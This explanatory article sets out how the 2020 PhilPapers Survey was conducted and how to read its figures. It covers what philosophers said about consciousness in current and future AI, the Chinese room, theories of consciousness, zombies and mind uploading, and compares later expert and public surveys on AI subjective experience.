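# The 2020 PhilPapers Survey and philosophers' views on AI consciousness

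## How the survey was run and how to read its percentages

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey polled academic philosophers on 100 questions, ranging from the existence of God to which animals and machines are conscious. David Bourget of Western University in Canada and David Chalmers of New York University ran it online from 15 October to 16 November 2020, and 1,785 philosophers completed it. The two also run PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, and PhilPeople, its companion directory of philosophers. They ran a smaller first survey in 2009. Bourget (2021), in *Results of 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, announced the 2020 results on 1 November 2021, and the journal *Philosophers' Imprint* published the full analysis in 2023. PhilPapers lists the 2020 survey as its most recent, so there appears to have been no third round.

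### What the survey is for

Bourget and Chalmers say that a survey like this gives future historians of philosophy a record of what the profession thought, and gives working philosophers better grounds for their frequent claims that "most philosophers" hold some view. Such claims affect which positions are taken seriously and which ones an author can set aside without argument, and they are often wrong. In *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2013) report that they asked philosophers to predict the 2009 results and that individual guesses were typically quite inaccurate. They did not repeat the exercise in 2020 because the first survey's results had become well known (PhilPapers 2020).

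Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that the survey's results are evidence about which philosophical views are true. Agreement among scientists is strong evidence for evolution or climate change, but they decline to treat agreement among philosophers the same way because it is not clear that philosophy tends to converge on the truth. The survey found that 39% of respondents accept or lean toward the view that some future AI systems are conscious, and Bourget and Chalmers do not offer this as evidence about the systems themselves.

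### Who took part

The target group had 7,685 members, chosen by the rules in PhilPapers' *Target Population*. In Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, Bourget and Chalmers included every permanent or tenure-track member of any philosophy department that grants bachelor's degrees and has at least four members, a total of 6,112 people. Elsewhere they included only philosophers with at least one publication in English, in departments with four or more such philosophers, which added 1,573. Everyone in the group got an email invitation, with reminders after about 10 and 20 days if they did not respond, and 23% completed the survey. Anyone else with a PhilPeople account could also take it, but the headline figures exclude their answers.

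Of the 1,785 respondents, about 1,430 (80%) placed themselves in the analytic tradition, the style of philosophy dominant in English-speaking universities. Only 113 chose the continental tradition, which includes Hegel and Heidegger. More than half (1,004) worked in the US, and the next largest group (203) worked in the UK. Just under 80% of those who stated a gender were men. The survey's results are therefore better described as the views of English-publishing, mostly analytic philosophers than as the views of philosophers in general.

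### Questions and answer options

Every respondent was given the 40 main questions and a random 10 of the 60 additional ones, and could then choose to answer more. Of the respondents, 522 stopped at 50 questions, 925 answered all 100, and 338 stopped somewhere in between. A typical additional question was randomly assigned to about 300 people and reached about 800 more who had chosen to continue. Newcomb's problem is a main question, but the questions on AI consciousness, theories of consciousness and mind uploading are all additional, so their headline percentages come largely from people who volunteered to answer more.

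The questions are short. The full text of one is "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?" Bourget and Chalmers defended the bare labels in 2009, arguing that longer descriptions would introduce their own ambiguities and that people would report the results in labels anyway. Bourget (2020), in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey is here*, told respondents to expect to spend 20 to 30 minutes on their 50 assigned questions, or about half a minute on each.

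Bourget and Chalmers chose the 70 new questions by consulting other philosophers, largely online, and looking for topics that at least half of the target group would know. A longer list of candidates from PhilPapers included "Artificial consciousness: possible or impossible?" and a similar question about human-level artificial intelligence, but neither was among the final 100 questions. AI consciousness comes up only in a question on other minds, where respondents say which of ten groups, from adult humans to particles, have some conscious members.

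For most questions, respondents could "accept" or "lean toward" one of the listed answers. They could also say that they were agnostic, that the question was too unclear to answer, that there was no fact of the matter, or that they were insufficiently familiar with the issue. Otherwise, they could write in an alternative view or skip the question. A new feature in 2020 let them judge each listed answer separately, for example by accepting one and leaning against another. On two questions, other minds and philosophical methods, this was the only way to answer, because Bourget and Chalmers did not expect most people to settle on a single option.

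### Reading a percentage

The published percentages add "accept" and "lean toward" together, so a settled conviction and a slight preference count the same.

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives two figures for many answers. For example, "50% (40%)" means that 50% endorsed the answer, alone or along with others (the inclusive figure), and 40% endorsed only that answer (the exclusive figure). When asked for the most important aim of philosophy, 55.8% endorsed understanding, but only 29.6% endorsed it alone. The inclusive figures for that question add up to about 175%, so they are not shares of a whole.

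"Other" covers people who were agnostic, held an alternative view or thought the question unclear. In tables that count exclusively, it also includes everyone who endorsed more than one answer. Some people counted as "Other" may therefore agree with listed answers. For example, on the choice between classical and non-classical logic, 76 people endorsed both, and another 35 wrote in "pluralism" as an alternative view, which means much the same thing.

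The survey's headline percentages exclude from the denominator everyone who skipped a question or was "insufficiently familiar" with it. This makes little difference for well-known topics but a large one for technical topics. For example, 108 philosophers accepted or leaned toward the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. They were 19.4% of those who gave an opinion and 9.7% of those who saw the question. The same exclusion raises the leading answer on Newcomb's problem from 23% to 39%.

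### Who is missing

Two selection biases affect the headline figures. The 23% who completed the survey are not a random sample of the 7,685 philosophers (respondent bias), and those who volunteered for extra questions are not a random sample of that 23% (enthusiast bias). Volunteers were somewhat more likely to be male and to be analytic philosophers.

Enthusiast bias does not affect the main questions, which everyone answered. Readers can correct for it on an additional question by counting only the people who got that question among their first 50, which were assigned by lot. This usually changes the result very little, but one exception is the question of whether respondents would choose immortality. Among everyone who saw it, 43.3% said yes and 39.9% said no. Among those who got it by lot, 36.7% said yes and 44.1% said no. However, the correction leaves only about 300 people, so chance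 alone can shift a percentage by about five points.

Respondent bias is harder to fix, because Bourget and Chalmers know little about the people who did not respond. They used the PhilPeople directory to estimate each philosopher's specialization from publications and gender from first names. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were over-represented by about half, and women's share of respondents was about three-quarters of their share of the target group. Bourget and Chalmers then gave more weight to answers from under-represented groups and less to the others. Few results changed by more than three percentage points. The largest change was in the share saying that true contradictions are impossible, which fell from 54.2% to 44.8%.

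They did not correct for region, which is only weakly connected with philosophical views, and they think other biases probably remain. A directory can show philosophers' gender and specialization, but reweighting by such traits would not reveal whether people with firm opinions about consciousness were more eager to take the survey.

Question order is a smaller worry. Answers to the trolley problem, which asks about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person rather than five, differed by about 12 percentage points depending on whether a related case came first. Bourget and Chalmers checked nine other pairs of questions, including the pair on theories of consciousness and other minds, and found no significant order effect.

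### Comparing 2020 with 2009

The 2009 survey put 30 questions to the members of 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries and strong in analytic philosophy. The 2020 survey repeated all 30 questions unaltered, but the headline figures from the two surveys are not directly comparable. The 2020 survey covered a much broader population and made it easier for respondents to endorse several answers. Its headline figures also leave out people who skipped a question or did not know the issue, whom the 2009 figures counted.

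On a like-for-like count, support for atheism rose slightly, from 72.8% in 2009 to 74.2% in 2020. Comparing the 2009 figure with the 66.9% in the 2020 headline table misleadingly suggests a fall of about six points.

The like-for-like count covers 100 departments that PhilPapers calls "comparable", chosen largely on rankings, as in 2009. It uses only exclusive figures and puts skipped and "insufficiently familiar" answers back under "Other".

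| | 2009 survey | 2020 survey | 2020, comparable departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers invited | 1,972 | 7,685 | 2,407 |
| Completed the survey | 931 | 1,785 | 648 |
| Response rate | 47% | 23% | 27% |

The response rate in comparable departments fell from 47% in 2009 to 27% in 2020, so some apparent changes of view may reflect differences in who replied. A second comparison, "same people", avoids part of this problem by following the 2009 respondents who answered again in 2020. It shows whether individuals changed their minds, while the comparison of departments is also affected by retirements and new hires.

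The main measure of change in both comparisons is swing, which is an answer's relative strength in 2020 minus its relative strength in 2009. Relative strength is the answer's exclusive percentage minus the average exclusive percentage of all the listed answers to that question. If 50% endorsed X and 30% endorsed Y in 2020, the average would be 40%, so X would have a relative strength of +10 and Y of −10. If X had a relative strength of +4 in 2009, the swing toward X would be 6 points. The swings on any question add up to zero, and if every answer loses the same amount to "Other", every swing is zero.

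A swing toward an answer can be large even if few more people choose it, because the swing also counts the rival answer's losses. Non-classical logic had one of the largest swings in comparable departments, at 6.7 points, but its share rose only from 15.4% to 17.0%. Most of the swing came from classical logic, which fell from 51.6% to 39.8% while "Other" grew. Among philosophers who took both surveys, most swings were under two points, which fits the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds.

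### Correlations and specialists

Discussions of the survey also often cite correlations and specialist comparisons. A correlation measures how far respondents who favor one answer also tend to favor another, on a scale from −1 to 1. Specialist comparisons set the answers of respondents whose declared area matches the question against everyone else's, excluding "Other".

The survey's percentages don't show why respondents hold their views. In 2020, 78% of specialists in philosophy of religion endorsed theism, compared with 17% of other respondents. Studying the arguments may have persuaded some of the specialists, but believers may also be more likely to enter the field.

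### Criticism of the format

The most common objection was that the questions come from a traditional, analytic canon. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept this objection as reasonable. They looked for questions from other traditions but found few that enough of the target group would know. They concede that they could have relaxed that requirement, and they apologize to respondents who felt alienated. They also agree that the listed answers often overlap or omit views, and say they should perhaps have made the options for combined and alternative answers more prominent.

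An essayist in the magazine The Point thinks these concessions miss the problem. The essayist argues that multiple choice itself distorts philosophy by presenting it as a set of clear questions with two or three possible answers, when much of the best work attacks the questions. One of the essayist's examples is Cora Diamond, who was plainly troubled by eating animals but argued that the familiar arguments against it misconstrue what is at issue. The survey offered only omnivorism, vegetarianism and veganism as answers, and adding questions from other traditions would not help someone in Diamond's position.

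Some evidence supports the essayist. In 2009, specialists rejected the choice they were offered 15.4% of the time, compared with 12.2% for non-specialists, and on nine of the 30 questions more than a fifth of specialists did so. Bourget and Chalmers took this as a sign that those debates need finer distinctions. Still, on most questions the large majority of specialists did not reject the choice, so the format seems to suit the analytic philosophers who make up most of the sample better than it suits the discipline as a whole.

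## Whether philosophers think AI systems could be conscious

In the other minds question, Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers "for which groups are some members conscious?" The ten groups included current and future AI systems. They added the question in 2020, so it has no 2009 figure. They did not define "conscious", but philosophers of mind usually use the word to mean having subjective experience, such as seeing colors or feeling pain. In all, 1,092 philosophers answered.

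| Group | Accept or lean toward | Reject or lean against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95.1% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| Cats | 88.6% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Newborn babies | 84.3% | 4.9% | 10.8% |
| Fish | 65.3% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Future AI systems | 39.2% | 26.8% | 34.0% |
| Flies | 34.5% | 38.4% | 27.1% |
| Worms | 24.2% | 46.6% | 29.2% |
| Plants | 7.2% | 79.7% | 13.1% |
| Current AI systems | 3.4% | 82.4% | 14.2% |
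| Particles | 2.0% | 89.1% | 8.9% |

More philosophers accepted consciousness in future AI systems than in flies. The comparison slightly favors AI, because "future AI systems" covers anything that engineers may ever build, and respondents could answer yes if they expected even one such system to be conscious.

Future AI also had the largest share of respondents who took neither side, at 371 people. About 50 of them took no side even on adult humans, which suggests that they objected to the question as a whole. The other 320 or so were willing to judge humans but not future AI. PhilPapers does not break this group down in its summary of the results. Some may have been agnostic, and others may have found the phrase "future AI systems" too vague. Of the 721 who took a side, 59% accepted future AI as conscious.

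In December 2019, Pablo asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the result (*PhilPapers survey mini-series*, 2019). The 59 participants jointly forecast 52.7%, about 13 points too high. They may have expected fewer philosophers to stay neutral.

### Why the corrected figures are lower

Bourget and Chalmers's tables of bias corrections give three more figures for future AI: 36.8%, 37.9% and 35.2%. All three are below the headline figure of 39.2%, mainly because their totals include the 72 people who skipped the question or did not know the issue. Including them raises the total from 1,092 to 1,164, so the same 428 acceptances make up 36.8% instead of 39.2%.

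The 36.8% figure is therefore not corrected for any bias, and it is the right baseline for the other two. Among people randomly assigned the question, 37.9% accepted, so there is no sign that volunteers inflated the result. Reweighting that group by gender and specialization gives 35.2%. If people who skipped the question are again excluded, the figure rises to roughly 37.5%, less than two points below the headline figure.

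### Could be conscious, or will be

The question's wording creates more uncertainty than the sampling does. Respondents had to say whether some members of a group "are" conscious, but future AI systems do not exist yet. Some respondents may have read this as a prediction that people will one day build a conscious AI, and others as a claim that people could build one.

A philosopher could think conscious AI is possible without expecting anyone to build it. For example, she might think that a detailed enough computer simulation of a human brain would be conscious, but expect a global catastrophe or a legal ban to stop anyone from building one. Anyone who predicts conscious AI, however, must also accept that it is possible. So if some respondents read the question as a prediction, the 39% figure understates the share who think conscious AI is possible.

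In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise about digital minds, defined as computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% probability that one will ever be created. When participants explained their timelines, the obstacle they mentioned most often was a catastrophe happening before anyone creates a digital mind.

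At least one participant objected that "possible" is ambiguous too. A conscious computer might be logically possible but still impossible under the laws of nature. A philosopher who thinks the laws of nature allow only living brains to be conscious could therefore answer yes or no, depending on which sense of "possible" they had in mind.

### Current AI meant the systems of 2020

The survey closed two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the 82.4% who rejected consciousness in current AI were not judging the systems of 2026. Those systems were still "future AI systems" then, but the 39.2% who accepted consciousness in some future AI might have been thinking of machines a century away, so that figure does not apply to the systems of 2026 either.

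By 2020, some scientists already thought that conscious machines might be close. In 2017, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two collaborators argued that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious, according to the book *AI and Consciousness*. Dehaene is the leading advocate of global workspace theory, which the book describes as probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness.

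Philosophers of mind were less likely than other respondents to accept that some AI systems in 2020 were conscious (0.9% compared with 4.3%, excluding "other" answers). The 0.9% is probably two people. However, philosophers of mind were more likely than others to accept consciousness in fish (78.3% compared with 65.9%), flies, worms and newborn babies.

Bourget and Chalmers report no significant difference between philosophers of mind and other respondents on consciousness in future AI. The LessWrong post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* gives figures for the comparable departments, where 43% of all 404 respondents and 43% of the 92 philosophers of mind accepted consciousness in future AI. Among the 44 specialists in the philosophy of cognitive science, 50% did, but a group that small could easily differ by seven points through chance. Specialists in the mind were more confident than their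 colleagues that the systems of 2020 lacked consciousness, but they were no more skeptical about future systems.

### The Chinese room

Another survey question concerned the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook, copies out the reply it gives and passes it back. People outside who read Chinese find the answers sensible and fluent. The person has done what a computer does when it runs a program, but still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

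A common reply is that the person is only one part of the room, as a processor is one part of a computer, and that the whole system of person, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that a person who memorized the rulebook and worked outdoors would be the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply respond that the memorized program would support an understanding of Chinese that the person does not share.

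The survey question on this debate was "Chinese room: understands or doesn't understand?" Of the 1,031 philosophers who gave an opinion, 17.8% said that it understands and 67.1% that it doesn't. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that another 6% called the question too unclear to answer. They had some reason to, because the question doesn't specify whether it means the person in the room or the whole system. Someone who accepts the systems reply to Searle would answer no for the person and yes for the system.

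Leaving out "other" answers, 40.2% of specialists in the philosophy of cognitive science, which deals with the scientific study of the mind, said that the Chinese room understands, compared with 18.9% of other respondents. But only 15% of philosophers of mind at comparable departments chose "understands", which is close to the figure for philosophers generally.

The 67.1% of respondents who said that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese may still think that AI could be conscious. Being conscious means having experiences of some kind, which doesn't require grasping what Chinese words mean. For example, most respondents think that some fish are conscious, and fish don't understand Chinese. A philosopher might also define understanding by what a system can do with language, and so accept that a machine could understand Chinese even if it has no experiences.

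Searle argued that a program alone is not enough for understanding, but he allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think. A philosopher could therefore agree with him about the Chinese room and still expect some future AI, built on different principles, to be conscious. This helps explain why 67.1% of respondents said the room doesn't understand, while only 26.8% rejected consciousness in future AI.

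Bourget and Chalmers found no significant effect from the order of the Chinese room and other minds questions, so respondents who had just considered Searle's argument were not detectably more skeptical about conscious machines.

### Later surveys

Researchers have since surveyed other groups about AI consciousness, usually asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people recruited through research groups on digital minds, academic networks, and AI research and policy organizations. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad warn that this recruitment method probably attracted too many people who find digital minds plausible or important.

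Differences between the groups suggest that the results depend heavily on who was asked. The median probability given for a digital mind by 2040 was 50.5% among researchers on digital minds, 35% in the group with philosophers and other academics, and 15% among forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, too few to support a firm conclusion.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, including Chalmers, used larger and less selective samples in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers who had published in leading venues and 825 US adults chosen to be nationally representative. Only 6.2% of the invited researchers took part, but the invitation did not reveal that the survey was about subjective experience, so interest in that topic could not have drawn them in.

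The table gives the median probability in each group that AI systems, or computer systems more broadly, have or will have subjective experience.

| | Caviola and Saad: selected experts, 2025 | Dreksler and colleagues: AI researchers, 2024 | Dreksler and colleagues: US adults, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the year of the survey | 4.5% | 1% | 5% |
| Within five to ten years | 20% (by 2030) | 25% (by 2034) | 30% (by 2034) |
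| By 2100 | 65% | 70% | 60% |

The surveys used different definitions, although the three groups' results look alike. Caviola and Saad included brain simulations but counted only systems with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly life can go for them. This minimum made their definition stricter. Dreksler and colleagues asked about AI systems with "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view" and set no minimum for welfare.

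The medians also don't show how widely respondents disagreed. The median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience, but the average was almost 29% because a minority thought "never" much more likely. The public was more skeptical, with a median of 25%.

These probabilities are median estimates. The 25% for 2034 means that the median AI researcher gave conscious AI a one-in-four chance of existing by then, not that a quarter of researchers expect it. The two measures differ widely in polls of the public. In 2023, one in five US adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, while the median adult in the 2024 survey put the chance at 5%. Both can be true if a minority is convinced and most people are doubtful.

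### Why 90% and 39% do not conflict

The median participant among Caviola and Saad's experts gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible. The PhilPapers Survey's 39% is the share of philosophers who accepted or leaned toward a claim. Confusing these two kinds of figures makes the experts seem to flatly contradict the philosophers.

The share of philosophers who accept conscious AI can differ from the average or median probability they give it. In a made-up example, 39 of 100 philosophers give it a 90% chance and accept it, 34 give it 50% and stay neutral, and 27 give it 10% and reject it. The share who accept it is 39%, but the median probability is 50% and the average is about 55%.

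That accounts for only part of the gap. The two surveys also asked different questions. Caviola and Saad asked about possibility in principle and explicitly included brain simulations, which some philosophers may not count as "AI systems". Some may also have read the PhilPapers question as a prediction. Caviola and Saad also looked for people already interested in the subject, while Bourget and Chalmers invited whole philosophy departments. The surveys do not show how much each difference contributes.

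Caviola and Saad also collected reasons, which the PhilPapers figures don't include. In one argument for digital minds, supporters imagine replacing a person's brain cells one by one with artificial parts that do the same job. At each step the person would think and behave as before. If experience required biology, it would have to fade or vanish at some point while the person went on thinking normally, which supporters find hard to believe. They conclude that experience depends on how a system is organized, not on its material.

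Skeptical participants doubted that link between organization and experience. Some thought consciousness might need a biological basis, or that a theory not yet proposed might rule out digital minds. A skeptic can accept that the artificial parts would preserve all of the person's behavior but deny that they would preserve the person's feelings.

### Using the 39% figure

Dreksler and colleagues cite the 2020 PhilPapers Survey as broadly in line with their own finding that people doubt AI is conscious now but think it may be later. The comparison is fair because few philosophers accepted consciousness in current AI and many accepted it in future AI. The PhilPapers Survey cannot support their more specific finding that both groups they surveyed think conscious AI is more likely than not by 2100, because Bourget and Chalmers did not ask for dates or probabilities.

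Some writers on AI welfare argue that developers should take precautions if there is a realistic possibility that a system is conscious. The survey modestly supports this argument, because it shows that conscious AI was not a fringe idea among the mostly analytic philosophers surveyed in 2020, and that fewer of them rejected it than accepted it. Reporting only that most philosophers did not accept consciousness in future AI would be accurate but misleading, since an even larger majority did not reject it.

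The 39% figure is the share of philosophers who accept that some future AI is conscious, not the probability that AI will be conscious. The difference matters when a decision depends on a threshold. Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and members of the public how confident they would need to be that an AI system has subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median answers were 65% and 67%, respectively. Those thresholds apply to confidence about a particular system, so the 39% figure can't show whether they have been met.

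## Theories of consciousness and whether a person survives uploading

Whether a machine could be conscious depends partly on what consciousness is. Bourget and Chalmers asked about this in a separate question, with five theories as answer options. The question was new in 2020, so it has no 2009 figure. 1,020 philosophers gave an opinion.

| Theory | Accept or lean toward | Claim | What follows for machines |
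|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | 33.0% | What a state does in a system makes it conscious, whatever the system's material | A machine with the right organization would be conscious |
| Dualism | 22.0% | Experience is something over and above the physical | Open: it depends on whether machines can have whatever links brains to experience |
| Identity theory | 13.3% | Conscious states are particular physical states of the brain | A machine without those physical states would lack those experiences |
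| Panpsychism | 7.5% | Consciousness is a basic feature of matter | The machine's parts would have some form of consciousness, but the whole machine might not |
| Eliminativism | 4.5% | Consciousness, as people usually conceive it, does not exist | No machine is conscious in that sense, and neither is any human |

Another 22.7% gave "other" answers. These are inclusive figures, and PhilPapers puts the exclusive ones for functionalism and dualism at 29.5% and 20.0%.

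The two main physicalist theories differ, for example, on what pain is. Functionalists hold that pain is roughly whatever state results from bodily damage and makes a creature wince, complain and avoid the cause. On this view, a silicon circuit that fully played that role would be pain. Identity theorists hold that pain is identical to a certain kind of nerve activity, so the circuit would not be pain, however similar its effects.

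Functionalism is the most compatible of the five theories with conscious machines, but its 33.0% support does not measure how many philosophers think such machines are possible. A functionalist might think that the functional role that matters includes fine details of nerve cells that no ordinary computer reproduces. People who reject functionalism can also accept conscious machines. On the other minds question, 428 philosophers accepted consciousness in future AI, while 337 favored functionalism on the question about theories. At least 91 of the 428 therefore did not endorse functionalism, though some of them may not have answered that question.

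Dualists can accept conscious machines too. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) argues that knowing everything about a system's physical structure would not tell you what its experience is like. He also thinks that a computer organized like a brain would be conscious, because he sees no principled reason why neurons could produce experience and silicon could not. Dualists were still less likely than other respondents to say that the Chinese room understands (correlation −0.35).

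### Panpsychists who doubt that particles are conscious

In *Materialism Remains the Majority View…But Only Just!* (2021), a post on his blog Conscience and Consciousness, the philosopher and panpsychist Philip Goff pointed out that 7.5% of respondents favored panpsychism but only 2.0% said that some particles are conscious, which seems inconsistent. He suspects that people thought about what neuroscience connects with consciousness when they judged which things are conscious, but looked for the best explanation of why experience exists at all when they chose a theory. Another possibility is that some panpsychists attribute consciousness to the universe as a whole, or attribute only a simpler precursor of it to particles.

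Similarly, forty-six people favored eliminativism, but only two denied that any adult humans are conscious. The others may have taken "conscious" in an everyday sense, such as being awake and aware, or declined to take a side. Either way, a respondent's theory of consciousness does not reliably predict their answers about particular groups, including AI systems.

### Why physicalism does not settle the matter

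A narrow majority of respondents (51.9%) accepted or leaned toward physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, while 32.1% favored non-physicalism. Physicalism leaves open whether a computer could be conscious, because it does not specify which physical things have minds. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, as Chalmers points out, but a simulated computer really is a computer. Physicalists disagree about which of these cases consciousness resembles.

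*It probably doesn't matter whether software can be made sentient* describes two hypothetical physicalists, Alice and Bob, considering the same computer. Alice thinks its high-level computations are enough for consciousness. Bob disagrees, perhaps because the computer is not organic or does not reproduce the finer workings of a nervous system. They agree about what the computer consists of and how it works. The paper treats their dispute as one about the meaning of a word, whereas *AI and Consciousness* assumes such disagreements are substantive.

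Philosophers who tie consciousness to life often share Bob's doubts. *AI and Consciousness* associates this biological view with Anil Seth, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Ned Block. Many people think that AI consciousness is impossible if consciousness is closely linked to biology, and more likely possible if it is not. But Saad warns in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that it is unclear what counts as a close link. The survey did not include the biological view among the five theories it listed, so it did not count the view's supporters.

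PhilPapers' summary gives only the totals for each question, not how functionalists and physicalists answered on AI consciousness. The published list of the survey's strongest correlations runs down to 0.35 and does not pair AI consciousness with either functionalism or physicalism, so neither correlation can be much stronger than that.

Support for physicalism hardly changed between the 2009 and 2020 surveys. In comparable departments it went from 56.5% to 57.4%, a difference that could be due to chance, while support for non-physicalism went from 27.1% to 25.8%. The 2020 headline figure for physicalism, 51.9%, comes from a wider sample and shouldn't be compared directly with the 2009 figure. One reason it is lower is that the wider sample includes more theists, who tend to reject physicalism (a correlation of −0.52).

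### The hard problem and zombies

The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why brain processes come with experience at all. Neuroscientists might explain how the brain detects damage and triggers a scream without explaining why the process hurts. A well-known illustration is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist in a black-and-white room who knows every physical fact about color vision but does not know what it is like to see red.

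In the survey, 62.4% of respondents said there is a hard problem of consciousness and 29.8% said there is not. Some physicalists must have said yes, because only about 48% of respondents did not endorse physicalism, though the comparison is rough because the two questions had different respondents. A physicalist can consistently hold that experience is physical but that nobody yet understands how.

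A "yes" to whether there is a hard problem of consciousness can also mean different things. SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) sides with those who deny the hard problem, but adds that it would be more accurate to say the problem exists only as the sum of the "easy" problems, which are questions about how the brain does particular things, such as telling colors apart.

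Philosophical zombies are imaginary beings physically identical to humans but without any experience. If they are possible, then the physical facts alone don't guarantee consciousness, and physicalism is false. Most physicalists therefore have to deny that zombies are possible. Some say nobody can coherently conceive of one. Others say zombies are conceivable but impossible, like water that isn't H₂O, which a person ignorant of chemistry could imagine.

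| Zombies | 2020, all respondents | 2009 survey | 2020, comparable departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconceivable | 16.4% | 16.0% | 13.1% |
| Conceivable but not metaphysically possible | 36.5% | 35.6% | 36.9% |
| Metaphysically possible | 24.4% | 23.3% | 19.9% |

"Metaphysically possible" means that the world could have contained zombies, even if the actual laws of nature rule them out. Support for this answer fell by 3.4 points in comparable departments, but rose from 20.2% to 21.7% among philosophers who took both surveys. The fall is therefore probably due more to changes in who answered than to individuals changing their minds.

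People who think zombies are possible can still expect conscious machines. They think a physical duplicate of a human could have lacked experience, not that an actual duplicate would lack it. They might also think the laws of nature would give experience to a suitably organized computer.

### Would a person survive uploading?

Mind uploading would transfer the organization of a person's brain to a computer. Bourget and Chalmers asked whether a person would survive or die if a digital emulation replaced their brain. Of the 1,016 philosophers who gave an opinion, 27.5% said the person would survive and 54.2% said the person would die.

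The other 18.4% included people who rejected the question's assumptions. SelfAwarePatterns reports that 4% thought there was no fact of the matter. In his public answers, recorded in PhilPeople's *My Survey Responses*, the philosopher Graham Oppy gave the alternative view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation is impossible.

The question does not specify how the replacement happens. Chalmers describes a destructive method, in which technicians freeze a brain, record its structure layer by layer and load the result into a computer. In a gradual method, tiny devices learn to imitate individual neurons and replace them one by one. A philosopher might think people would survive the gradual method but not the destructive one.

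The case for survival has three premises:

1. The emulation is conscious.
2. The emulation continues the person's psychology. It has their memories, beliefs and character, and has them because the person did.
3. Psychological continuity of this kind is enough for a person to survive.

Someone who thinks computers can't be conscious will reject the first premise and answer "death". But someone who expects conscious machines may give the same answer because she rejects the third premise. She may think the emulation would be a new person with the old one's memories.

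Wang combines both objections in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*. If the upload is not conscious, its continued existence is worthless to the original person. If it is conscious, the consciousness belongs to the upload, not the original.

The 54.2% is therefore not a count of skeptics about machine consciousness. 551 philosophers answered "death", but only 293 rejected consciousness in future AI. Even if all 293 also answered "death", that leaves 258 who accepted conscious AI, took no side or did not answer that question.

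### Chalmers on whether the upload would be conscious

Chalmers defends the first premise with a more detailed version of the earlier argument about replacing brain cells one by one with artificial parts. During the replacement, experience could vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain.

If experience vanished suddenly, replacing one part would have to end it. Engineers could instead divide that part into ten smaller parts and replace them one at a time. Experience would then either fade over the ten steps or vanish at one of them. If it vanished, the engineers could divide that smaller part again. If experience never faded, replacing a single neuron, or something even smaller, would eventually have to make the difference between a full mental life and none, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely.

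If experience faded, the person might lose all sensation of color while still describing sunsets and believing that nothing had changed. Chalmers thinks it implausible that a conscious person could be so wrong about their own experience. He concludes that experience would most likely remain throughout and that a complete upload would be conscious.

He acknowledges two weak points in the argument. It assumes a computer can reproduce everything relevant that brain cells do. It also shows only that the alternatives are hard to believe, since gradual replacement could in principle turn people into zombies.

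Massimo Pigliucci (2014) replied in the same book with *Mind uploading*, in which he doubts both that uploads would be conscious and that people would survive as uploads. John Danaher, who reviewed the reply for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, says Pigliucci gives four reasons to doubt that uploads would be conscious: two against the theory that the mind is a kind of computation and two against functionalism. Danaher finds merit in some of Pigliucci's arguments but thinks others fail to engage with what Chalmers wrote.

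### Would the upload be the same person?

Even if the upload is conscious, Chalmers does not think this settles whether the original person survives. A perfect twin would have the same organization and the same kind of experience as you, but if someone killed you, you would not survive just because your twin did.

He develops the worry with a case in which a computer copies Dave's brain without harming it, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural to say that BioDave is still Dave and keeps his house and friends, while DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave when the original brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could make him Dave.

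One response is that a person survives as whichever later being continues them most closely. That is BioDave if he exists, and DigiDave if he does not. On this view, whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happens to another body, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Chalmers leans toward thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it. Danaher reports that Chalmers thought gradual replacement could allow survival.

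In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading a person is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel, and not a particular thing, like one printed copy. A novel survives the burning of a copy because other copies carry the same text. But if people were like that, one person could have as many instances as a book has copies. Goldwater adds that the leading theories of personal identity treat minds as particular things and are therefore incompatible with uploading. A defender of survival could reply that a particular thing can change its material over time and that uploading is an extreme case of this. The Dave case makes that reply harder to defend, because two beings continue from one person.

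### What the teletransporter adds

In another thought experiment, a teletransporter destroys a person's body and builds a molecule-for-molecule duplicate from new matter. The duplicate has a living brain, so hardly anyone would doubt that it is conscious. The case therefore largely avoids the dispute about machine consciousness, and the remaining question is whether psychological continuity is enough for survival.

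| | Survival | Death | Survival among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 47% |
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 34% |

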